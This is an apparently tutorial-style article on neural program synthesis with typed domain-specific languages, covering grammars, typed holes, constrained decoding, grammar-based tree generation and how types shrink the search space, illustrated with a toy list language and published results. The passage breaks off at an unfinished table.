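# Neural program synthesis in typed domain-specific languages

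## What does it mean for a generator to write only valid programs?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a description in English or a few inputs with their correct outputs. It can also be another program, as Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) point out in their survey *Program Synthesis*. For example, someone who wants a faster version of a slow routine can use the slow routine as the specification. Neural program synthesis gives part of the job to a neural network, which learns from many existing programs to predict which program, or which next piece of one, is likely to fit the specification.

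Almost every synthesiser works by search, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. According to Gulwani and colleagues, the best tool in 2017 for finding shorter equivalents of existing code could explore a space of 10^79 programs, but rediscovering an expert's version of MD5, a standard hash function, would have meant exploring 10^5943. One way to shrink the search is to use a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. Its primitives (the built-in values and operations) and the rules for combining them define it completely. Flash Fill, the feature of Microsoft Excel that completes a column from a few examples, searches a DSL of string operations. Its designers had to make that language expressive enough for the tasks people bring to it but small enough to search.

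A small language also lets its designer state exactly which programs are legal and then build a generator that can produce only those programs.

### A toy language

Take a DSL for lists of whole numbers, with two types, `int` and `list`, and nine primitives:

```
x        : list                 the input
0, 1     : int
head     : list → int           first element
sum      : list → int           total of the elements
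sort     : list → list          ascending order
reverse  : list → list          back to front
take     : int → list → list    take n l = first n elements of l
add      : int → int → int
```

The arrows separate arguments from result, so `take` needs an int and then a list, and returns a list. If the input `x` is [3, 1, 2], the program `head (sort x)` returns 1 and `take 1 (sort x)` returns the list [1].

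This toy language is a cut-down relative of the one in *DeepCoder* (2016), an early system in which a neural network predicts from input-output examples which functions a program will contain. DeepCoder's language has fifteen functions, and the toy leaves out the five that take another function as an argument, such as MAP and FILTER. It adds the constants and `add`, which DeepCoder's language lacks. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) still uses the original as a test domain.

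A grammar fixes which strings count as programs at all. For the toy language one line is enough, with E standing for any expression and the bars separating the alternatives:

```
E ::= x | 0 | 1 | head E | sum E | sort E | reverse E | take E E | add E E
```

Parentheses only show grouping. To parse a string is to find out how the grammar could have produced it, and the result is a syntax tree, with operations at the nodes and their arguments below them:

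```
take
├── 1
└── sort
    └── x
```

A grammar defines the form of programs but not their meaning. A DSL also needs an evaluation function, which computes the output of any program on any input.

### Types, typing rules and holes

The one-line grammar does not distinguish numbers from lists, so it allows `take x 0`, which would take the first [3, 1, 2] elements of the number 0. Types rule out such programs. A type is a label for a kind of value, and it determines which operations make sense on that value. In an example language of strings and integers from *EcoSearch* (2024), a program that joins "Hello" to a number must first convert the number with a function called `cast`.

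A typing rule gives the type of an expression on condition that its parts have certain types. By convention the conditions stand above a line and the conclusion below it. The rule for `take` is:

```
 a : int     b : list
----------------------
   take a b : list
```

Every primitive has one such rule, and those for `x`, `0` and `1` have no conditions. An expression is well-typed if some stack of rules ends in it, and that stack is its typing derivation:

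```
               x : list
            ---------------
 1 : int     sort x : list
----------------------------
   take 1 (sort x) : list
```

No derivation ends in `take x 0`, because the only rule for `take` requires an int as its first argument and the only rule for `x` makes it a list.

In languages where programs introduce their own variables and functions, the rules must also track which names exist at each point. The usual notation is Γ ⊢ e : T, which means that expression e has type T given the names and types recorded in Γ. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation in its rules for a core of TypeScript, the typed version of JavaScript. A toy program cannot introduce names, so its Γ never changes and the notation can omit it.

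That makes a shortcut possible. Split E into one symbol for lists and one for integers:

```
L ::= x | sort L | reverse L | take I L
I ::= 0 | 1 | head L | sum L | add I I
```

These two lines generate every well-typed program and no others. The tool in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (2021) builds such a grammar automatically from a DSL's primitives and the type the user requests. This method does not work for ordinary programming languages, because the grammar expands each symbol without regard to its surroundings, while whether a variable may appear in a given spot depends on what the program declared earlier. Mündler and colleagues note that grammars of this kind cannot express type systems in general.

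An unfinished program has holes, places where code is still missing. Sketch, a system that Gulwani and colleagues describe, lets a programmer write `??` for an unknown integer in otherwise ordinary code. If a program multiplies its input x by `??` and the result must equal x + x + x, Sketch fills in 3. A typed hole also records the type that must go there. In `take ?int (sort ?list)`, the first hole can hold only an integer and the second only a list. Both types come from reading the typing rules upwards, from the conclusion to its conditions.

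Typed holes were familiar to programmers before synthesisers relied on them. *Live Functional Programming with Typed Holes* (Omar, Voysey and colleagues, 2018) shows a half-written sorting function in the Hazel editor, with a hole in place of the result and a panel stating that the hole expects a list of integers. Many older tree-based editors had no such panel because they guaranteed only a well-formed tree. *Hazelnut* (2016), the theory behind Hazel, also guarantees that every edit state has a type. Similarly, a program generator can guarantee correct types as well as valid syntax if it uses typed holes instead of plain ones, because a hole marked `?list` admits only four fillings (`x`, `sort ?list`, `reverse ?list`, `take ?int ?list`) of the nine that the one-line grammar would allow.

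### Four nested sets

Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the specification is one example: [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3]. Every string a generator might emit falls somewhere in a series of four sets, each inside the one before.

| Set | A member | Why it is not in the next set |
|---|---|---|
| All strings | `take ) x` | The grammar cannot produce it |
| Strings that parse | `take x 0` | The arguments have the wrong types |
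| Well-typed programs | `reverse x` | It returns [2, 1, 3] |
| Programs that meet the specification | `sort x` | |

The same layers appear in real code. Mündler and colleagues give a TypeScript function that has converted a piece of text into a number called `num` and breaks off in the middle of a call, at `parseInt(num`. They consider five continuations. A semicolon breaks the syntax. The letters `ber` turn `num` into `number`, a name that nobody declared. A pair of parentheses calls a number as if it were a function. The continuation `, 10)` looks natural, and the language model CodeLlama 34B wrote it, but `parseInt` takes text and `num` is a number. Only `.toString()` leads to a program that compiles. A syntax check catches only the first of the four mistakes, which is fairly typical. Among the TypeScript programs that failed to compile in their tests, about 6% failed on syntax and 94%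 on types.

Researchers call a generator's output correct by construction when it satisfies a stated rule because the generator could never take a step that breaks it. The rule is nearly always that the output must belong to the second or third set. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) provide a strong form of this guarantee for sLua, a typed variant of the scripting language Lua, covering syntax, types and variable scope. They use "correctness" to mean that a script properly uses the functions available to it. A game script could meet all three requirements and still do something unintended, such as opening the wrong door.

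A language can also be designed so that the outer layers disappear. NetSyn, the synthesiser in *Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming* (2019), writes programs as sequences drawn from 41 functions on integers and lists, and any such sequence is a valid program. This suits its method, which makes new programs by splicing and mutating old ones and would otherwise have to discard the invalid results.

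Types rule out only some incorrect programs. The program `sum x` is well-typed, but it returns an integer, so a generator that starts from the hole `?list` can never produce it. However, `reverse x` has the same type as `sort x`, so the toy type system cannot distinguish them. Types also don't guarantee that a program will run without problems on every input. For example, `head x` is well-typed, but an empty list has no first element. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022) describes HEAD in DeepCoder's language as returning a special NULL value in that case.

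So the final step is normally to search the well-typed candidates, run them on the examples, and keep one that passes. *Neural Program Search* (Polosukhin and Skidanov, 2018) used ten tests for each task: three that the search could use, and seven held back to check whether the program it returned was correct. The held-back tests are needed because a wrong program can satisfy the examples by accident. If the example above had been [3, 2, 1] → [1, 2, 3], `reverse x` would have passed. Gulwani and colleagues report that for the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", Flash Fill's language may contain millions of consistent programs, most of which don't do what the user intended.

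Deductive synthesis, one of the oldest approaches, is an exception. It starts from a complete logical specification, proves that a suitable program exists and extracts the program from the proof, so the program meets the specification by construction. Gulwani and colleagues note that the specification is often as hard to write as the program, and that the proof search may never finish.

### Sound and complete checkers

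Most of the current interest in these guarantees comes from large language models, which write code as text. A model generates text in tokens, which are strings of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the request and the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. (A temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens are drawn; at zero, the software always picks the most likely one.) Suppose the text so far is `take`. A decent model might put most of its probability on `1`, some on an opening parenthesis and a little on `x`. Over enough draws, `x` will come up. This process doesn't check the text against a grammar or typing rules, and whatever the model has learned about them only makes some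 tokens more likely than others.

To enforce the rules during writing, the software needs a checker, a procedure that decides whether a partial program can still be completed to a valid one. An ordinary compiler cannot do this because it rejects all unfinished programs. The check can be subtle even in the toy language. The text `take (s` can still become `take (sum x) x`. Adding one letter gives `take (so`, which has no valid completion because only `sort` begins with `so`, and `sort` returns a list where `take` needs an integer.

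A checker is sound if it lets through nothing invalid, and complete if it blocks nothing valid. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, put this in terms of sets. Let T be the valid programs of the target language and C the programs that the checker allows. Soundness is then C ⊆ T, completeness is T ⊆ C, and a checker with both properties has C = T. If T is the set of well-typed toy programs, a checker that tests only syntax is complete and unsound, because `take x 0` gets past it. A checker that tests types properly but forbids `take` altogether is sound and incomplete, since it blocks `take 1 (sort x)`. The two-line grammar for L and I gives a checker that is both. (Theorists also call a type system sound when its well-typed programs cannot go wrong in certain ways as they run. That is a property of the language, whatever checker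 anyone builds for it.)

A generator for a full programming language usually has to give up one of the two properties. Mündler and colleagues chose to keep soundness for TypeScript, and their checker accepts only part of the language. Biagiola and colleagues note that it does not support forward references, which are calls to functions defined later in the program. When the model writes such a call, the function's definition does not exist yet, so the checker rejects a program that the TypeScript compiler would have accepted. Soundness also covers only finished programs, so a generator that runs out of time or tokens leaves a fragment that may not compile.

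### Three ways to get valid programs

In *generate and discard*, the model writes a whole program without constraints, then the parser and type checker run on it, and the program is thrown away if it fails. In *blocking bad tokens*, or constrained decoding, a checker rules out every token that cannot lead to a valid program before the model chooses the next one. *Building only legal trees* uses program trees instead of text. The generator starts from a single typed hole and keeps filling holes with primitives of the right type, so it can never produce `take x 0`.

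## How can a neural network build a program as a tree instead of as text?

Number the nine alternatives in the toy grammar:

```
1  E → x         4  E → head E      7  E → reverse E
2  E → 0         5  E → sum E       8  E → take E E
3  E → 1         6  E → sort E      9  E → add E E
```

Each line is a grammar rule, and each E to the right of an arrow is a new hole. A tree generator starts from a single hole. The network scores every rule that fits the hole. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one rule, and replaces the hole with that rule's right-hand side. This repeats until no holes remain.

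If the generator always fills the leftmost hole next, it visits the tree in what programmers call pre-order. Here is `take 1 (sort x)`:

| Rule drawn | Program so far | Open holes |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `?` | 1 |
| 8 | `take ? ?` | 2 |
| 3 | `take 1 ?` | 1 |
| 6 | `take 1 (sort ?)` | 1 |
| 1 | `take 1 (sort x)` | 0 |

The program is now the sequence 8, 3, 6, 1. The network never has to produce parentheses, because the software adds them when it prints the tree.

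The toy grammar has only one kind of hole, so all nine rules always fit. The grammar of a language like Python has many kinds, and a rule that makes a return statement does not fit a hole for a function's parameters. (With the two-line grammar for L and I, the same procedure produces only well-typed programs.)

Induction on the number of steps proves that every finished tree parses. The tree starts as a bare E, which the grammar can trivially produce from E. Each step replaces one E with the right-hand side of a rule for E, so if the grammar can produce the partial tree before the step, it can also produce the one after it. Once no holes remain, the grammar can produce the whole program, so the program parses. The method can also generate every program that parses, since each has a syntax tree, and reading that tree in pre-order gives a sequence that the generator could have drawn.

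The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a network with random weights would also write only programs that parse, though nearly all of them would be useless. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the generator finishes, because each `take` fills one hole and opens two.

### Scoring rules on a partial tree

Whether a rule suits a hole depends on the rest of the program. In `take ? (sort ?)`, both holes carry the symbol E, but `1` is a sensible choice for the first and `x` for the second. A network therefore needs a description of each hole that reflects its place in the program. *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues, 2016) presents a network that computes one by passing information up the tree and then back down.

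Their network learns a vector (a list of numbers) φ(s) for every grammar symbol s and another, ω(r), for every rule r. For every rule it also learns two small networks: f, which works upwards, and g, which works downwards. On `take ? (sort ?)`, leaving out the keywords, the calculation goes like this:

1. Both holes start with the same vector, φ(E).
2. On the way up, f for `sort` turns the vector of the hole below it into a vector for the `sort` node. Then f for `take` combines that with the vector of the other hole into one vector for the root. The root vector now summarises the whole tree, but it has lost track of where things are.
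3. On the way down, g for `take` turns the root vector into two vectors, one for the first hole and one for the `sort` node. Then g for `sort` produces a vector for the hole inside `sort`.

Each hole gets a new vector, φ′, that depends on the whole tree and on the hole's position in it. The two holes now have different vectors, although they began with the same one.

An expansion e is a choice of one hole together with one rule that fits it. Bhupatiraju, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Deep API Programmer*, reused the network and wrote its last step as two formulas:

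```
z(e) = φ′(hole) · ω(rule)
π(e) = exp(z(e)) / Σ exp(z(e′))
```

The dot product z multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a hole has the vector (1, 2), and the rules for `1`, `x` and `add` have the vectors (2, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −1). The scores are 2, 1 and 0. If these were the only rules, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

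The sum runs over every legal expansion in the tree, so `take ? (sort ?)` has eighteen terms, nine for each hole. Each draw picks both a hole and its expansion, so the generator can fill holes in any order. The order does not affect the induction. The sum has no terms for illegal expansions, so the generator never draws them.

Parisotto and colleagues applied this to a large subset of Flash Fill's string language. Programs in this language join pieces of text, each of which is either a constant or a stretch of the input between two positions. A hole for a position accepts only two rules, one for a fixed index and one for the place where a pattern matches. To connect the program to the task, a separate network encodes the input-output examples as a vector, and the software attaches that vector to every leaf before the upward pass. The researchers made their own training data by enumerating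 programs of up to 13 instructions, generating inputs for them and running them to get the outputs.

On 1,000 programs absent from the training data, the network's single best guess succeeded 63% of the time. With 100 samples per task, at least one succeeded for 94% of tasks. Success required only the right output on the task's set of examples.

The researchers also trained a plain sequence network to write the same trees as a flat string of symbols and brackets. With 100 samples, it solved 42% of the tasks, while a tree network with the same example encoder solved 91%. They suggest that the number of decisions may explain the gap, because a 13-instruction program takes at most 13 expansions but about 100 symbols in the flat format. That format used an opening and a closing bracket for every node, which put text at a disadvantage in the comparison.

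Real tasks were harder for the tree network, which solved 38% of 238 string problems from the Excel team and online help forums, even with 2,000 samples each. Program size was the main obstacle. Only 110 of the problems had a solution within 13 instructions, and the network solved 83% of those. In one near miss, the program was supposed to turn "617-444-5454" into "(617) 444-5454" but returned "(617 444-5454". The program was grammatical, but the grammar doesn't constrain the brackets in the program's output.

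Bhupatiraju and colleagues used the same network but replaced the language's low-level string operations with 135 ready-made functions, such as one that finds a city name. Their system solved 45% of the same 238 problems.

### A checker beside a text generator

A tree generator needs the grammar from the start. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) wanted to benefit from the grammar while still generating tokens, even when nobody has written the grammar down. They used Karel, a teaching language with loops and conditionals but no variables, whose programs move a robot around a grid. The network saw five pairs of before-and-after grids and had to write a program that worked on those and on a sixth, unseen pair.

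One version used constrained decoding. At each step, a handwritten syntax checker determined which tokens could not come next, and the software added minus infinity to their scores. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the softmax then gave those tokens zero probability. The vocabulary was small enough to check every token.

In another version, a second neural network replaced the handwritten checker and learned alongside the first. It received the program so far but not the grids, so it could learn only the form of programs. Its output x went through the function −exp(x), which is always negative, so it could lower a token's score but never raise it. An extra term in the training objective discouraged it from lowering the scores of tokens in known valid programs.

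The table shows the share of tasks that each network solved with its top prediction. The larger network in the last row had as many parameters as the network with the learned checker.

| | 1 million training programs | 10,000 training programs |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 71.9% | 12.6% |
| Handwritten checker | 72.1% | 9.8% |
| Learned checker | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| No checker, larger network | 73.7% | 13.1% |

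With a million training examples, guaranteeing valid syntax improved results by 0.2 percentage points, and a bigger network without the guarantee did better. Bunel and colleagues conclude that the network can learn the syntax from that much data. With 10,000 examples, the model with the handwritten syntax checker did worst of the four, and the one with the learned checker did best. The researchers think the learned checker may have picked up which programs are unlikely as well as which are illegal.

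Changing the training objective improved results more than any of the checkers did. Ordinary training penalises a network for writing a correct program that differs from the reference answer. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward any program that worked on the grids, their best variants reached 77.1% with the full data and 25.3% with the small set.

With the learned syntax checker, all of the model's 50 most likely programs per task parsed, as did 99.79% of the top 100. With the checker switched off and the rest of the model unchanged, none of the top 50 parsed. But these results come from one set of tasks and don't guarantee that the next program will parse. The value −exp(x) is always finite, so an illegal token keeps some probability, however small. More importantly, the second network learned its rules from examples, and nothing forces them to match the grammar. The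 induction requires every step to be a legal move, which no one can prove here.

Measured against the handwritten checker, the learned one was neither sound nor complete. It let some illegal tokens through, which does little harm if the main network gives them low probability anyway. It also blocked some legal tokens, mostly ones that were rare in training, and the main network cannot restore them. This does the most harm on tasks that need an unusual construct.

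### When syntax errors are already rare

Later systems replaced the special tree network with an ordinary transformer (the standard architecture for language models), trained to predict the next rule in a sequence such as 8, 3, 6, 1. *GrammarT5* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) did this for Java, Python and C# with models of up to 220 million parameters. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, GrammarT5 made no syntax errors. Between 6% and 14% of the programs from comparable text models failed to parse, some of which contained `&&`, which other languages use for "and". GrammarT5 solved 33% of the exercises within 80 attempts, compared with 24% for CodeT5, a text model of the same size.

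Much of that advantage probably came simply from avoiding syntax errors. Of the exercises that GrammarT5 solved and a two-billion-parameter text model did not, the text model made syntax errors in 62%. Larger and better-trained text models now rarely make such errors, so the advantage could have disappeared.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, tested this on two open models, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. They trained each model further on about 10 billion tokens of Python, once as plain text and once as grammar rules, with the same settings. The text versions made fewer than three syntax errors on the benchmarks, but the grammar versions solved more tasks. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GramTrans*, ran a similar comparison on three models. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the first attempt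 on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

| Experiment | Model | Plain text | Grammar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 43.9% | 63.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.6% | 63.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | StarCoder 1B | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.4% | 69.3% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 64.9% | 67.9% |

The representation helps in every row, by 13 to 20 points in one experiment and 3 to 4 in the other. The second improvement is probably smaller because Zhang and colleagues trained their models on about four million pairs of instructions and answers, which brought the plain-text versions to a much higher level and left less room to improve. Their estimate is the safer guide to how much a finished model would gain. Across HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both, the average gain was between 2 and 3 points.

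Liang and colleagues suggest that grammar rules can help even a model that already writes valid code, because they make small mistakes easier to distinguish from correct code. For example, `a + b % 2` and `(a + b) % 2` differ only by a pair of parentheses as text, but their trees have different operations at the top. In a collection of human mistakes and their corrections, the average wrong program was about 14 edits away from the right one as text and 27 as rules. Liang and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell right programs from wrong ones, and the grammar models did better than the original text models. However, the grammar models had also had the extra Python training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

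Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models do better with notations that are easier to parse. In ordinary Python, an expression that begins with `a` could turn out to be a sum, a function call or just `a`. In the easiest notations, called LL(1), the next token always determines which rule applies. The toy language is like this, because the token `take` identifies its rule. The researchers wrote one small mathematical DSL in four notations and trained the same model on each. Accuracy fell steadily from 82.0% for the easiest notation to 80.4% for the hardest.

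They then rewrote Python itself into an LL(1) notation, for instance by moving operators to the front. This notation is still text, but it did slightly better than grammar rules on average for all three models. Most of the remaining benefit of grammar rules may therefore come from a clear notation, which doesn't itself guarantee that programs follow the grammar. A model that has learned to predict rule sequences can still predict a rule that doesn't fit the current hole, so its programs are guaranteed to follow the grammar only if the software blocks such rules.

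All three studies come from overlapping teams centred on Peking University, and none of their grammar models has more than 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues say this was the largest scale their computing resources allowed. It is therefore unknown whether the gain holds in models many times larger, which may make different kinds of mistakes.

Tree generation is also useful for specialised tasks such as mutation testing, in which software plants artificial bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them. A planted bug is useless if it does not parse. *Advancing Language Models for Code-related Tasks* (2026) covers two bug generators, LEAM and LEAM++, which choose a grammar rule for each unexpanded node. All of their output parsed, and their bugs resembled real faults more closely than those of earlier tools.

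### What the tree costs

A small DSL requires only modest resources. The toy language needs nine output symbols, and a computer can generate millions of training programs. The weakness is that these programs don't closely match what people want, as the drop from 94% on made-up tasks to 38% on real ones suggests, although program length accounts for much of the drop.

For a general-purpose language, the model needs a new output vocabulary. GrammarT5 uses 3,981 rules for Python, Java and C# together, and Liang and colleagues added about 1,200 entries for Python alone. These additions are small compared with the tens of thousands of tokens a language model already has. Longer sequences are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues found that grammar rules took 1.7 to 2 times as many tokens as plain Python, which slows training and generation. Their LL(1) notation took about 1.2 times as many tokens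 as plain Python, and a partial version of it took only 1.04 to 1.05 times as many.

Names and constants are hard to fit into a grammar because a separate rule for every name in a large body of code, such as "identifier → isodd", would make the vocabulary enormous. Parisotto and colleagues fixed in advance the list of constant strings that a program could contain, so their system could not solve tasks that needed any other string. Zhu and colleagues instead spell a name in pieces, each with its own rule. The name `isodd` becomes `is` followed by `#odd`, where the `#` marks the last piece. This lets the model write any name, including names of variables that do not exist.

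Pretraining data is another difficulty, because nearly all the code that language models are trained on is text. Building a grammar model therefore means converting a large body of code and training on it again. Liang and colleagues had about 10 billion tokens of converted code. OpenCoder, a text model of similar size, had more than 900 billion tokens, and its base version scored 70.6% on MBPP, compared with 68.3% for their model.

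Conversion to trees also loses some material, because a snippet that breaks off halfway or mixes code with prose may have no syntax tree. For the same reason, a grammar model is awkward for completing a half-written line, and Zhu and colleagues went back to plain tokens for that task. Retraining requires the model's weights, so this method does not work for someone who can use a model only through a company's interface.

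## How much do types shrink the space of programs to search?

A generator that follows the nine-rule toy grammar always writes programs that parse, but most of them are ill-typed. If it puts `sort` where a number belongs, everything it builds under `sort` is useless. Typed holes prevent this, and how much work they save depends on the language.

### Filling a typed hole

The procedure needs a partial program and a list of everything in scope (the variables and primitives) with their types.

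1. Pick a hole. Its type is the goal.
2. Collect every variable and primitive whose result type can match the goal.
3. Put one of them in the hole.
4. Open a new hole for each of its arguments, with the type that the argument must have.

These steps repeat until no holes remain. For example, choosing `take` for the goal `?list` gives `take ?int ?list`, and the candidates for `?int` are `0`, `1`, `head`, `sum` and `add`.

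Osera (2019) describes this kind of search as type checking with the inputs and outputs swapped. A type checker starts from a program, while a synthesiser starts from the type and has to produce the program. The swap causes a difficulty in the usual rule for applying a function e1 to an argument e2:

```
 Γ ⊢ e1 : τ1 → τ2     Γ ⊢ e2 : τ1
----------------------------------
          Γ ⊢ e1 e2 : τ2
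```

The synthesiser has only τ2, the type of the result. The argument type τ1 does not appear below the line, so reading the rule upwards leaves it unknown. The four steps solve this by first choosing a primitive, whose declared type supplies τ1.

In the toy language, two types match only if they are the same. Many languages also have polymorphic functions, which work for more than one type. The standard example is `map`, which applies a function to every element of a list:

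```
map : (a → b) → list a → list b
```

Here `a` and `b` are type variables, which can stand for any type. Matching now requires unification, which finds values for the variables that make two types equal. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) searches for readable programs that imitate neural controllers. It uses this version of the procedure and applies the result of each unification to the remaining holes.

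Suppose the toy language gains `map`, and its type `list` becomes `list int`. A function hole accepts any primitive, including one that still lacks its last argument, such as `add 1`. For the goal `list int`, unifying `list b` with `list int` sets b to int and leaves a open:

```
map ?(a → int) ?(list a)
```

The two holes share the type variable `a`, so filling one changes the type of the other. If `x` goes into the list hole, `a` becomes `int` and the function hole becomes `?(int → int)`. That hole accepts `add ?int` but not `sum`, and one possible result is `map (add 1) x`, which adds 1 to every element of `x`.

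If the generator starts with the function hole, it can put `sum` there, since `sum` takes a list and returns an int. Then `a` becomes `list int`, and the other hole needs a list of lists. The input is a flat list, and the only function that could return a list of lists is `map`, which would itself need a list of lists. The program can never be finished, although every step passed the type check.

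### Counting the toy programs

According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024), programs that parse often vastly outnumber those that are well-typed. Both are easy to count in the original toy language, which lacks `map`.

The depth of a tree is the number of nodes on its longest path from top to bottom, so `x` has depth 1 and `take 1 (sort x)` has depth 3. Let T be the number of trees up to some depth in which every operation has the right number of arguments, whatever their types. The language has three primitives without arguments, four with one and two with two. The count for the next depth is therefore

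```
T′ = 3 + 4T + 2T²
```

For well-typed programs, let L be the number that return a list and I the number that return an integer:

```
L′ = 1 + 2L + I·L
I′ = 2 + 2L + I²
```

The terms of L′ count, in order, `x`; `sort` and `reverse` applied to any list; and `take` applied to any integer and any list. The starting values at depth 1 are T = 3, L = 1 and I = 2.

| Maximum depth | All trees (T) | Well-typed lists (L) | Well-typed integers (I) | T divided by L |
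|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 33 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 2,313 | 51 | 76 | 45 |
| 4 | 10,709,193 | 3,979 | 5,880 | about 2,700 |
| 5 | about 229 trillion | 23,404,479 | 34,582,360 | about 9.8 million |

The five list programs at depth 2 are `x`, `sort x`, `reverse x`, `take 0 x` and `take 1 x`. At depth 4, types reduce the search by a factor of about 2,700. Most of the reduction comes from excluding ill-typed programs, which leaves 9,859 of the 10.7 million trees. Requiring the result to be a list removes 60% of those.

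The factor grows quickly because an operation with two arguments needs both to have the right type, so the savings from the two arguments multiply. Types also let a generator reject programs before they are complete. At a maximum depth of 4, the partial program `take x ?` has 2,313 completions, and one type check on the first argument eliminates all of them.

The number of well-typed programs also grows quickly with depth, and it has roughly half as many digits as the total. A computer that can test 11 million programs could cover every tree up to depth 4 without types, or a little under half of the list programs up to depth 5 with them. In this language, a 2,700-fold reduction therefore adds about one level of depth, and searching deeper requires a way to choose which well-typed programs to try first.

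### Compiling the types into a grammar

The two-line grammar for L and I already captures the types, and adding the depth to each symbol captures the depth limit too. L3 stands for a list expression of depth at most 3, I2 for an integer expression of depth at most 2, and so on:

```
L4 ::= x | sort L3 | reverse L3 | take I3 L3
L3 ::= x | sort L2 | reverse L2 | take I2 L2
I3 ::= 0 | 1 | head L2 | sum L2 | add I2 I2
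L2 ::= x | sort L1 | reverse L1 | take I1 L1
I2 ::= 0 | 1 | head L1 | sum L1 | add I1 I1
L1 ::= x
I1 ::= 0 | 1
```

Starting from L4, these 25 rules generate exactly the 3,979 programs in the table. The symbol I4 is missing because no list program of depth 4 can contain an integer expression of that depth. After this step, the generator follows an ordinary grammar and needs no type checker. A neural network can attach probabilities to the grammar's rules.

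When the tool in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* compiles a grammar, it replaces each polymorphic primitive with one copy for each type up to a size limit, for example a `take` for lists of integers and another for lists of strings. This makes the grammar larger but avoids inferring types during the search. The paper's experiments used programs of depth 6. DreamCoder, a synthesiser that adds new functions to its own language as it learns, keeps the type variables and infers types while generating programs.

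Grouwstra (2020) points out in the master's thesis *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* that, for types without variables, type-directed search is equivalent to a grammar with types as its symbols, so compiling the types into a grammar loses nothing. Polymorphism breaks the equivalence. With five basic types, `map` needs 25 copies, one for each choice of its type variables a and b. Counting lists of those types as well gives ten types and 100 copies, and without a limit on type size the number is infinite.

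### Holes that nothing can fill

The hole for a list of lists is an instance of a general problem called type inhabitation, which asks whether any expression of a given type can be built from what is in scope. The original toy language never runs into it, because `x`, `0` and `1` can fill any hole immediately. But suppose it gains two primitives that use a new type, `bool`, for true and false:

```
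if   : bool → list → list → list
not  : bool → bool
```

A generator can now write `if ?bool ?list ?list` and try `not` in the first hole, since `not` returns a bool. But `not` also takes a bool, and nothing else in the language can supply one, so the generator could write `not (not (not ...` forever.

For a language with finitely many types, a short calculation removes such traps before the search begins:

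1. Mark every type that has a variable or a constant. Here those are `list` and `int`.
2. Mark the result type of every primitive whose argument types all have marks.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds no new marks.
4. Delete the types without marks and every rule that mentions them.

This is a fixed-point pass, meaning it stops when another round would change nothing. It has to stop, because every round except the last marks at least one new type. In the example, `bool` never gets a mark, so step 4 deletes `if` and `not`. If the language also had `less : int → int → bool`, the first round of step 2 would mark `bool`, and both primitives would stay.

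With a depth limit, the pass runs on symbols such as L3 instead of whole types. The smallest bool is something like `less 0 1`, which has depth 2, so `if` can appear at the top of a program of depth 3 but not of depth 2. The tool in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* removes symbols that no expression can fill from its grammars, as well as those that no program can reach.

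In richer languages, it is harder to tell whether a hole can be filled. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, which *Type-Directed Synthesis of Products* (2015) uses to explain one line of synthesis research, a type can be read as a theorem and a program of that type as its proof, so a hole can be filled only if the corresponding theorem has a proof. An algorithm can always decide this for simple function types, although it may take very long, but no algorithm can decide every case for languages with unrestricted polymorphism. Practical tools usually set a depth limit, search within it and backtrack when they fail.

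### Where types help little

Types don't shrink the search space when every function takes and returns the same type. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe a solver for ARC, a collection of puzzles that each require inferring a transformation of coloured grids from a few examples. The solver combines 142 handwritten functions that each take one grid. If they all also return a grid, then all of the about 2.9 million possible chains of three functions type-check.

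Languages for numerical control come close to this. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* searched for a program that swings a pendulum upright, using a DSL in which nearly everything is a decimal number. Of the DSL's 17 constants, functions and inputs, all but the comparison "greater than" can fill a hole for a number.

A language with several types can still have many primitives of the same type. Adding eight more list-to-list functions to the toy language raises the number of well-typed list programs at depth 4 from 3,979 to 23,971. The ratio of all trees to well-typed ones rises to about 4,300, because the new functions also create many new ill-typed trees. But the search has six times as many well-typed programs to try, and types don't distinguish `sort` from the nine other functions that now share its type.

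Types also don't rule out equivalent programs, such as `sort x` and `sort (sort x)`. Removing these duplicates requires separate rules about what the operations compute.

### Giving a neural network the types

Besides filtering candidates, types could help the network choose among them. Grouwstra tested this by adding the types of the input-output examples, the rules and the holes to the inputs of the tree network of Parisotto and colleagues. The programs were in a small subset of Haskell, a functional language with polymorphic types, and each had at most three nodes. The table shows the share of test tasks for which at least one sampled program worked, averaged over four training runs.

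| | 20 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
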